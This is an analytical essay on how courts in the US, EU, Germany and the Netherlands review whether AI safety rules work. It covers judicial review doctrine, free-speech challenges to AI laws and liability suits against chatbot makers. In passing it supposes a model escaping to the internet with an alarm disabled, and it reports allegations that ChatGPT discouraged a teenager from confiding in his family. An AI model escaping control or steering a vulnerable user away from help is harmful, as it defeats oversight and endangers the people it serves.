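If the nonprofit finds a rule it can attack, the judge will normally decide the case from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it made the rule. She will ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained itself reasonably. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that courts have relied on records and reasons because they can't reproduce an agency's expertise. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." When courts do examine the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it was plausible rather than correct.

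The record also ends too early to show whether a rule worked. A testing rule that looked sensible in 2027 might prove useless by 2030, but a judge reviewing the 2027 decision wouldn't normally see what happened afterwards. The nonprofit could ask the agency to change the rule and then challenge a refusal, which would bring newer evidence into the record. Even then, the judge would decide only whether the agency had given adequate reasons for leaving the rule alone, and US courts are especially deferential about such refusals.

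In *Loper Bright* (2024), as Caputo describes, the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. Judges can now more readily rule that an AI agency has misread its statute, but the decision doesn't give them better evidence about whether the statute is preventing harm.

The English procedure is even less like an evaluation. Sales (2024), a UK Supreme Court judge, sets out the usual approach in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*. The court asks whether the public body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a decision within the range of reasonable responses, and in some cases whether the decision was proportionate. It "will not consider the merits of a decision". Usually nobody gives oral evidence, experts appear only if the court needs help with the technical context, and neither side has to hand over its documents.

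English judges rely instead on a "duty of candour", which obliges the public body to explain all the relevant facts. This saves considerable time when both sides agree on what happened and dispute only the law. The duty is less useful for judging performance, because a regulator that has never measured the rate of incidents cannot disclose it.

Sales expects court procedure to change when governments use AI to make decisions. Judges may need experts, and perhaps cross-examination, to understand how an opaque system graded someone's visa application. He warns that this will be slow and expensive. The change would make courts better at examining technical evidence, but they would still use that evidence to decide whether officials had treated the applicant lawfully.

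### What the judge may order

Even when a claimant wins, the court often leaves the substance of the decision to the public body. In *Norton*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a law that required the Federal Communications Commission to write certain regulations within six months. If the commission missed the deadline, a court could order it to produce them but could not dictate their contents. An English court that finds a decision unlawful will typically cancel it and tell the public body to decide again. The body can often then reach the same result lawfully.

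The justices in *Norton* would not order the bureau to obey its general duty to protect the wilderness, because a judge would then have to decide whether it had obeyed. The judge would have to supervise the bureau's daily work and settle policy disagreements without the necessary expertise or information. An order telling an AI agency to "supervise developers effectively" would have the same defect.

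*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, divides this work among several bodies. It strengthens the AI Office's powers over two groups of AI systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a formal demand for information or a decision to inspect the company. If the Office imposes a fine, the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

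The judges can replace the Office's fine with one of their own, but they would be deciding what one company should pay for one breach. They could increase the fine without learning whether fines make AI companies more careful.

National judges have a narrower task. In some countries, officials need a judge's permission before they can search business premises. Under the regulation, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. The judge cannot review whether the investigation or inspection is necessary, or demand information from the Office's case file. A judge in Dublin could therefore stop officials from searching more of a building than their suspicions justified, but could not refuse permission because the Office was investigating the wrong company or because its previous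 inspections had achieved nothing.

The regulation creates one useful check on inaction. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach and asks the AI Office to look into it, the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The explanation goes to national officials, who may know enough about the case to notice if it is weak.

### Why the limits may be sensible

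Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known defence of keeping such questions away from judges in "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication", published in 1978, after his death. Fuller thought a trial is fair because each side can present evidence and arguments to the person who will decide. This works badly for problems he called "polycentric", in which every part of the answer affects every other part.

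Fuller compared such a problem to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the rest. In one of his examples, a collector left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which paintings. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and some other picture more. A judge can't settle the ownership of each painting separately, and the museums can't argue sensibly about one without knowing what will happen to the others.

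AI testing raises the same problem. Suppose the nonprofit asks a court to make developers spend six weeks on hostile testing for biological risks before every release. Few people can do that testing well, so some of them would have to stop looking for cyber risks. Small developers might be unable to hire anyone. Large ones might keep new models in internal use for longer, where their duty to report incidents is less certain. Safety improvements that came in a new model would also arrive six weeks late. The right length of testing depends on all these effects, but the testers, the small developers and most of the public would not be in the courtroom.

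Fuller recognised that nearly every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, and that the difficulty is judging when there are too many. Courts decide tax cases, for example, although a ruling for one taxpayer can affect thousands of others. His argument is therefore a poor reason to keep judges away from AI altogether, but a much better reason not to ask them to redesign a testing regime.

In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a political scientist and lawyer, distinguished historical facts, which are events between the parties to a case, from social facts, which are the recurring patterns of behaviour on which policy depends. Trials are designed to establish historical facts. A court could find out whether a model reached the internet on a particular night and who had disabled the alarm. But cross-examining the engineer on duty that night won't show whether a testing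 rule makes such escapes rarer across the industry, which is a social fact.

Horowitz also pointed out that judges don't choose their cases. The dispute that reaches court may be unusual, but the ruling will govern ordinary ones too. Courts also have no routine way to learn what a ruling achieved. Horowitz studied a 1971 order that required Washington, D.C., to spend roughly equal amounts per pupil on teachers in its elementary schools. Officials evened out the spending partly by moving specialist teachers between schools, and he concluded that this did little for the poor children the judge had wanted to help. In the terms used for AI rules, officials complied with the order, but it was not very effective.

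### Judges who did supervise institutions

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, thought this picture of courts was out of date. In "The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation" (1976), he described the traditional lawsuit as a dispute between two parties over past events, which ends when the judge decides who pays. Federal judges were by then handling a different kind of case, about segregated schools, prisons and mental hospitals. These cases involved many groups and concerned how an institution should operate in future. The parties negotiated much of the court's order, and the judge might then oversee it for years.

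Chayes argued that judges had several advantages. They were outside the bureaucracy they were examining and fairly safe from political pressure. They had to answer a well-founded complaint, whereas a legislature could ignore it. The opposing sides had strong reasons to dig up information, and a judge could appoint experts to investigate further. A court could also bring in more of the affected people whose absence worried Fuller. A judge who kept the case open could learn the results of an order and change it, which would address Horowitz's worry that judges never found out what their orders did.

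Charles Sabel and William Simon developed this reply in "Destabilization Rights" (2004). They accepted that many early court orders, which gave institutions long lists of detailed commands, had worked poorly. But they saw judges moving to a more experimental method, in which the court finds that an institution has broken the law and tells everyone involved to negotiate goals and ways of measuring progress. The parties try something, publish the results and revise the plan. The judge makes it impossible for the institution to carry on as before, but she doesn't need to know the solution in advance, which greatly weakens Fuller's objection.

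*Brown v. Plata* (2011) shows how far a court can go. California had built its prisons for just under 80,000 people and was holding about twice as many. In 1995 a federal judge found that the state was not giving mentally ill prisoners adequate care, and appointed a special master to monitor improvements. Twelve years later the master reported that care was deteriorating. In a separate case about physical illness, the state agreed to improve care but didn't. The judge in that case found in 2005 that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days, and he transferred control of prison medical care to a manager he chose.

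When that failed to solve the problem, a three-judge panel concluded that overcrowding was the main cause. It ordered California to reduce its prison population within two years to 137.5% of the number its prisons were designed to hold, which meant removing roughly 40,000 people. The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four. The courts in this case did judge institutional performance. They studied death rates, staff vacancies and waiting times, and heard evidence on whether a smaller prison population would endanger the public.

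The order gave California a target and let it choose the method, much as Sabel and Simon recommend. The state sent many lower-level offenders to county jails instead of prisons, later shortened some sentences, and reached the target in early 2015. But the change also had effects outside the prisons, as in Fuller's web. Some county jails filled up, and the economists Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found that car thefts rose after the change, but found no clear increase in violent crime. The quality of care was much harder to fix than the number of prisoners, and litigation about it continued for more than a decade after the ruling.

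### A regulator that is merely ineffective

The prison cases show that judges can assess a large institution if they have enough time and help. But the judges in those cases had the authority to do so because California was violating prisoners' constitutional right not to suffer cruel and unusual punishment. The nonprofit suing the AI agency has no comparable right to rely on.

The prisoners in *Plata* did not each have to prove that bad care had already injured them. The Supreme Court accepted that the system as a whole put sick prisoners at substantial risk of serious harm. AI safety is also about risk, but the prisoners' situation was different because California had locked them up and they couldn't seek treatment anywhere else.

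When the danger comes from a private party, the US Constitution requires much less of the government. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had repeated warnings that a father was beating his small son, but they left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the boy's constitutional rights, because the government generally has no duty to protect people from private violence, except in situations such as when it holds them in custody. An AI agency that fails to restrain a private developer is in much the same position as those social workers.

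European human-rights law goes further. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who said their government was exposing them to dangerous heat by doing too little about climate change. The court found serious gaps in Switzerland's climate rules, including the lack of a national limit on remaining emissions. A similar argument about AI might succeed against a government with no meaningful rules. It would be weaker against one whose rules weren't working, because the court left states considerable freedom to choose their methods. The judges in the Swiss case could also rely on decades of climate science about what emissions do, while nobody has comparable evidence about which AI safeguards prevent disasters.

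Sabel and Simon's own theory doesn't cover the merely ineffective regulator either. They would have courts step in when an institution persistently fails to meet its legal obligations and ordinary politics can't correct it. Prisoners easily meet the political condition because they are unpopular and many can't vote. Frontier AI less clearly meets it because it threatens voters in general, though one could argue that rich companies have enough influence to block reform. But an agency could read every framework on time, inspect on schedule and penalise every broken promise without changing the number of serious incidents. A court would then have no reason to step in, because the agency would have met its legal obligations.

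Congress could change some of this. *Lujan*, *Norton* and *Heckler* mostly interpret statutes, so a new statute could give the AI agency precise duties, specify when it must enforce the rules, or allow judges to review its work more broadly. In *United States v. Texas*, the majority suggested that Congress might even let people sue over weak enforcement if it had caused them concrete harm. But Congress can't abolish the requirement of an injury, because it comes from the Constitution.

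A broader power of review would not give judges better evidence. A law could require the agency to "reduce serious AI incidents" and let injured people sue if it failed, but even a halving of serious incidents could take about two decades of records to detect. Unlike a researcher, a judge can't answer "we don't know yet" and has to rule for one side. The side with the burden of proof would usually lose, whether claimants had to show that the agency had failed or the agency had to show that it had succeeded.

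Congress would get more from the courts by giving the agency duties that a judge can check, such as inspecting each large developer once a year, publishing the number of incident reports, or completing a review of the rules by a fixed date. If the agency hasn't done one of these things, a judge can order it to.

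## When judges do ask whether a rule works

Some legal tests require a judge to consider whether a rule works, or at least whether the government had good reason to expect it to work. Six of these tests matter for AI. They differ in how much evidence they require and in which side loses if the evidence is unclear, as evidence about AI safety rules nearly always is.

### Whether an agency reasoned well

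A US court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case on this test, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a car-safety rule that the government had dropped before it took effect.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation told carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which protect people who don't buckle up. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seat belts that close automatically. The department estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in 99% of new cars, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts permanently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under a new president, decided that it could no longer predict much benefit and dropped the rule. Insurers, who pay for crash injuries, sued.

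The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts the evidence before it, or gives an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had ignored an important option, which was to require airbags if detachable belts were the problem.

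Five justices also thought that NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody unplugs it, so people too lazy to buckle an ordinary belt would keep using an automatic one. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The majority accepted NHTSA's objection that these drivers might not be typical, but held that an agency can't justify a decision merely by saying there is "substantial uncertainty".

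The challenger has to show that the agency reasoned badly, but an agency that repeals a rule must explain why. A nonprofit suing an AI agency would have a much better case if the agency had repealed a testing requirement than if the agency were merely ineffective. The agency would have to discuss the evidence and consider obvious alternatives, such as a better test, and couldn't simply reply that nobody knows whether testing reduces risk.

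Winning such a case doesn't guarantee a stronger rule. The justices sent the question back to the government, which adopted a new rule in 1984 that would have lapsed if enough states had required people to wear seat belts. Congress didn't require airbags until 1991.

Judges also defer more to agencies when the science is unsettled. Earlier in the month it decided *State Farm*, the Court said in a nuclear-waste case that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Elliott (2021) objects that the Court didn't need this remark to decide the case, and that no court has explained how this special deference differs from the ordinary kind. But according to Harvard EELP's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted* (2025), courts are still particularly deferential on scientific and technical questions, even though they no longer defer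 to agencies about what a statute means. An AI safety agency could describe most of its work as prediction at the frontiers of science.

The test would be harder to apply if the agency used AI to weigh the evidence. As Arvind Salem points out in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, officials can't be sure which factors affected a model's output, so they can't rule out the ones Congress excluded.

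### Whether lawsuits improve a regulator

Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, studied how this kind of review affects an agency over time. They read all fifteen cases from 1972 to 2014 that challenged the science behind the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) national limits for common air pollutants, such as lead, ozone and soot. A single appeals court in Washington decided nearly all of them. The EPA has to review the limits every five years, so the same court judges its work repeatedly. The suits come from industry, when it thinks a limit is too strict, and from environmental groups, when they think it is too lax.

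The researchers first sorted the scientific arguments into types and recorded how judges dealt with each. A trial run showed no pattern, so they dropped that method. They then filled in a questionnaire for each case, and the answers mainly showed how differently judges had treated similar problems. On a third reading, they looked for change over time and found three periods.

In the 1970s neither the EPA nor the judges had a clear idea of what a good scientific explanation should contain. Between 1980 and 2010 the judges improvised, with some barely looking at the science and others examining it closely. Meanwhile the EPA was improving its methods, and from 2006 it overhauled them. It set out how it would rank studies, giving most weight to experiments that expose volunteers to a pollutant under controlled conditions, and how it would set a limit from a range of results. Outside scientists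 and the public could comment on the analysis.

After 2010 the judges could measure the EPA against its own method. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), they said the agency had to give precise reasons whenever it departed from the advice of its scientific committee. They upheld the ozone limit that protects health but sent back a separate limit that protects public welfare, which includes things like crops.

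Fisher and colleagues conclude that the courts served as a "necessary irritant" and that the agency and the judges helped each other improve. They have fairly good evidence that the EPA's reasoning improved but, as they acknowledge, weak evidence that lawsuits caused the improvement, because the EPA might have made the same progress without them, or made it faster. They also chose the programme as a best case, and one of them, Pascual, worked for the EPA. They found their pattern by rereading the cases with it in mind, and at least one ruling from 2012 doesn't fit. They studied the agency's reasoning and not pollution, so even proof that lawsuits improved that reasoning wouldn't show that the lawsuits made the air cleaner.

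One series of cases suggests how a lawsuit can lead to a stronger rule. In 2006 the EPA kept its yearly limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisers wanted a lower one. Several states and environmental groups sued, and in 2009 a court sent the limit back to the agency because it hadn't adequately explained how the limit protected health. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. Manufacturers challenged the new limit and lost in 2014. But a new president had taken office in 2009, and the agency might have tightened the limit without the lawsuit.

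Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats in the 1970s led NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, to stop writing ambitious rules. It turned instead to recalls of defective cars, which judges readily supported but which did less for safety. Wagner (2020) also warns in *It isn't Easy Being a Bureaucratic Expert* that judicial review can weaken an agency's incentive to develop expertise.

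An AI regulator that wanted to follow the EPA's path would first have to publish its method. The method might specify how much weight the regulator gives to a developer's own tests compared with an outsider's. The EPA took more than 35 years to reach that point, in a field with far better data.

### What free-speech law makes a government prove

Many AI laws require companies to publish something or bar people from publishing something, so opponents often challenge them under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government then usually bears the burden of proof, and how heavy that burden is depends on which standard the judge applies.

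For commercial speech, such as advertising, the government must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't restrict more speech than necessary. Few tests in US law come closer to requiring proof that a law works than this one, known as the *Central Hudson* test after a 1980 case. *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) shows how demanding it can be. Florida banned accountants from phoning or visiting potential clients uninvited because it feared fraud and a loss of independence. It offered no studies, or even an anecdote about an accountant who had misbehaved in this way. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the accountant who sued, holding that a government must demonstrate that the harm is real and that the restriction "will in fact alleviate" it "to a material degree".

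The Supreme Court applied a more forgiving test in the two *Turner* cases. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast channels because it feared that many broadcasters would otherwise fail. In 1994 the Court asked for more evidence, which the parties spent 18 months gathering, and in 1997 it upheld the law five to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable conclusions from substantial evidence and said it was not asking whether Congress was right, so a law can pass this test even if it achieves nothing.

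Strict scrutiny is much harsher. It normally applies when a law singles out speech because of its content, and it requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused aggression, and it said that California "bears the risk of uncertainty". A court using the *Turner* approach might have accepted the same studies as a reasonable basis for the law.

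### AI laws under challenge

The clearest defeat for an AI law so far came in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited many deceptive digital fakes about candidates and elections and let anyone who received one sue. Kohls challenged the law within minutes of its signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

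Judge John Mendez suspended California's law on election deepfakes in October 2024 and held it unconstitutional in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny and accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that it could have used less restrictive means, such as fact-checking and speech that answers the fakes. This is partly a judgement about effectiveness, because an alternative counts only if it would protect elections about as well as the law, and California had to show that fact-checking would not.

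Mendez also found parts of the law too narrow because they punished fakes that would hurt a candidate but not fakes that would help one. Legislators could have fixed this by covering both, but a judge can't add to the law. Mendez therefore treated the gap as another reason to strike it down, and voters lost protection against the fakes it did cover.

In the same month, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed in September 2025. The challengers' brief of March 2026 mainly defends the ruling on AB 2655, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary. In Montana, a federal judge restricted enforcement of a law that requires labels on campaign deepfakes, as Ambarian reported in September 2026 (*Judge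 restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The judge sided with a political action committee accused of breaking the law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

Laws that make developers disclose information have done better so far. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. Extracts from his order, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), show him leaning towards the *Central Hudson* test. When xAI questioned whether the information had any value for consumers, Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it.

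Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The dispute is largely about which side should lose when evidence is lacking. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal faulted the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals". On appeal, xAI argues that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal agreed this was insufficient but then speculated about what the state might prove later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). If that description is fair, xAI has a good point, because the Supreme Court has said that whoever must prove something at trial must also show it at this early stage.

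California answered in July that the information helps people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state and wants a more relaxed standard for laws that give consumers accurate facts about products. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists the appeal as still in the briefing stage. AB 2013 has applied since January 2026, so somebody could now check whether consumers read the summaries or act on them, and the results would be better evidence than either side's prediction.

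The result matters for SB 53, which also requires developers to publish information, including their safety frameworks. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which removes some grounds for objecting, but it sees the free-speech claim as potentially a broader threat to disclosure laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their products might harm children, partly because it forced them to express opinions. A developer who didn't want to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk would probably cite that case. California could reply that preventing a catastrophe is a much stronger interest than satisfying curiosity, but it would find it harder to prove that publication helps.

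Judges can rule in some lawsuits without considering evidence of whether a law works. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The judge didn't discuss whether the company was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). xAI has appealed. In April it had also sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined its side (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). xAI argues, among other things, that the Act is too vague, which a judge can decide by reading the Act without considering its effects.

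### Proportionality in EU law

EU judges ask whether a measure is suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. They apply this test lightly to legislation, so it is a weaker check on effectiveness than its wording suggests.

In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile phone companies challenged an EU regulation that capped the price of calls made abroad. The Court of Justice held that legislators have broad discretion over complex economic choices, so a challenger has to show that a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". The companies failed to show this. The Commission had studied several options beforehand and found that callers were paying an average of €1.15 a minute, more than five times the wholesale cost. The companies suggested capping only the wholesale prices they charged one another. The Court replied that the companies might not have passed the savings on to customers.

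The judges look at what legislators knew when they acted. In *Jippes* (2001), a case about the EU's policy of not vaccinating livestock against foot-and-mouth disease, the Court said that a law's validity can't depend on hindsight about how well it worked. If the AI Act's testing duties turned out to be useless, that alone wouldn't make them invalid.

An AI company might have a slightly stronger case than Vodafone did, because the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act didn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties later. But a missing study doesn't make a rule manifestly inappropriate, and legislators can rely on other evidence.

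### Duties to keep protection adequate

German constitutional law does allow for hindsight. In the 1970s a farmer challenged the permit for a new type of nuclear reactor near his land at Kalkar. The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the law that allowed such reactors was valid. In 1978 it held that it was, and that citizens must accept risks so remote that practical reason rules them out. But it added a condition. If new developments that legislators couldn't foresee decisively undermine the basis of a law, the constitution may oblige them to reconsider it. (The reactor never opened, and its site is now an amusement park.)

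The challenger carries a heavy burden. In a 1981 case about aircraft noise, the court said it would step in only if a law had clearly become inadequate and legislators had either done nothing about it or done something obviously wrong. A German law on frontier AI might become outdated within a year, but a judge could reply that everyone had foreseen rapid progress.

The same court went further on evidence in a 1993 abortion ruling, which required legislators to ensure that officials systematically collected the data needed to judge the law's effects. For someone assessing an AI law, an order like that could be more useful than a verdict on whether the law is good enough, because it would start the record needed for a later comparison.

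The European Court of Human Rights can also require a state to protect people from danger. In 1993, methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish dump and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. The court held in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) that the right to life requires rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities. This duty covers private businesses as well as public ones.

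In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the case of the older Swiss women, the court applied similar thinking to climate change. It asked whether Switzerland had set a timetable and intermediate targets, kept them up to date, and given evidence of whether it was meeting them. Switzerland had missed one of its own earlier targets. The court also didn't require the women's association to prove, as claimants usually must, that better rules would have prevented the harm. The association had to show only that measures the state had failed to take could have had a "real prospect" of reducing it.

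That standard is far easier to meet than the statistical ones. A claimant in an AI case might meet it with experiments in which a safeguard stopped attacks, though the government would still be largely free to choose a different safeguard. The judges also can't enforce their rulings. Two months after the Swiss judgment, both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

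### A system that nobody could check

A Dutch court struck down a law on an automated system called SyRI because its safeguards were too weak. SyRI combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil-liberties groups, a trade union and two writers had sued.

The Dutch government had to justify the intrusion into people's private lives by SyRI, its system for detecting fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The government wouldn't reveal how the risk model worked, so the judges couldn't verify what it said about the model. People had no right to be told automatically that the system had flagged them, and no independent party had to approve each project beforehand. The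 government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

The government's secrecy counted against it in this case. In most challenges to weak rules, secrecy helps the defendant because the claimant can't prove what is hidden. But the ruling depended on the state itself processing people's data, so it is much less useful to someone who fears a private developer's model.

### Who can use these tests

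Most of these tests protect people from rules they object to. A company can say that a rule costs it money or forces it to speak, and ask the government to justify the rule. But someone who thinks the same rule is too weak usually has to show that the government has failed badly.

| Test | Who must prove what | Can it be used against a weak rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's reasons (*State Farm*) | Challenger: the agency reasoned badly | Yes, most easily when an agency repeals a rule |
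| US free speech (*Edenfield*, *Turner*) | Government: the law serves its aim | No |
| EU proportionality (*Vodafone*) | Challenger: the measure is manifestly inappropriate | Rarely |
| Duty to correct a law (*Kalkar*) | Challenger: the law has clearly become inadequate | Yes, but the bar is high |
| Human-rights duty to regulate (*KlimaSeniorinnen*) | Claimant: missing measures had a real prospect of helping | Yes, mainly where rules are absent or have serious gaps |
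| Safeguards on state systems (*SyRI*) | Government: the intrusion is justified | Yes, if the state uses the system |

Suppose a law makes developers carry out six weeks of hostile testing and publish the results. A careful study finds that the law cut serious incidents by between 0% and 60%. A developer challenges the duty to publish. Under strict scrutiny the government would probably lose, because it can't prove that publication helps. Under *Turner* or *Vodafone* it would probably win, because legislators made a reasonable prediction. A resident then sues to extend the testing to twelve weeks. She would probably lose under *Kalkar*, because the study doesn't show that six weeks is clearly inadequate, and under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because the government has chosen a defensible method. The evidence is the same in every case, and only the strict scrutiny ruling would change the law, by weakening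 it.

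## What lawsuits against AI companies show about the rules

A person injured by an AI product can sue the company that made it instead of the government that failed to prevent the injury. This avoids most of the obstacles to public-law claims. A bereaved parent clearly has a right to sue, a court can order the company to pay damages, and the parent doesn't need an agency decision to challenge. State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices.

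The judge or jury in a lawsuit against an AI company decides whether that company behaved lawfully, so any evidence the case produces about a safety rule is a by-product. That evidence can still be good, because a lawsuit can force the company to disclose information that no AI regulator has seen.

### How a suit can test a rule

Much of the value of a US lawsuit comes before trial, during discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that discovery can cover a company's design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even if the company later wins.

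A case against General Motors (GM) shows what discovery can reveal about a regulator. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. In 2007 and again in 2010, the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, considered complaints about airbags in such cars and decided not to open an investigation. An engineer working for the Melton family's lawyer compared ignition switches and found that GM had quietly changed a faulty part. GM settled confidentially in 2013 and began recalling cars the next year. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

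Experts then try to establish whether the product caused the injury and whether a safer design would have prevented it. With a chatbot, an expert could send the victim's messages to the same model with a stronger safeguard and count how often the replies improve. That could show that the safeguard would have changed the conversation, but not that the victim would have survived. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, so uncertainty about that balance can count against the company.

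In a negligence claim, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care. Following industry practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable. A jury could similarly find that every frontier developer tests too little.

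In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and protect the kind of person who was hurt. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can try to rebut. SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue under it for most breaches, but a breach might still create this presumption in an ordinary negligence suit. That would give developers another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague.

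Courts usually treat a company's compliance with safety laws as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, because those laws tend to set minimum standards. Congress can make an exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law claims about its safety.

Lawsuits can help legislators judge whether a safety law works. Suppose a law requires six weeks of adversarial testing and a model later injures someone. If the developer did the testing and the jury still finds it careless, the law may require too little. If the developer skipped the testing and experts show that it would have exposed the flaw, the law looks sound and the problem is compliance. If experts agree that the tests would have missed the flaw anyway, the law may require the wrong tests. However, each of these findings concerns a single accident,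 and juries rarely explain their verdicts.

### Two families' cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed that October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She also alleged that the chatbot's sexual messages to her son broke a Florida law protecting minors. That claim might have shown how much weight a court gives to a chatbot maker's breach of a statute.

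The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that this matters because product law is well developed and sometimes harsh.

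No jury applied that law to Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, about ten months before the planned trial. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026)). *Garcia* therefore showed that such a claim could survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but the court did not decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. By then it faced lawsuits, hostile press coverage and new legislation, any of which could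 have prompted the change.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* that August. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Discovery could establish what testing, if any, the company cut and what happened to the flagged messages.

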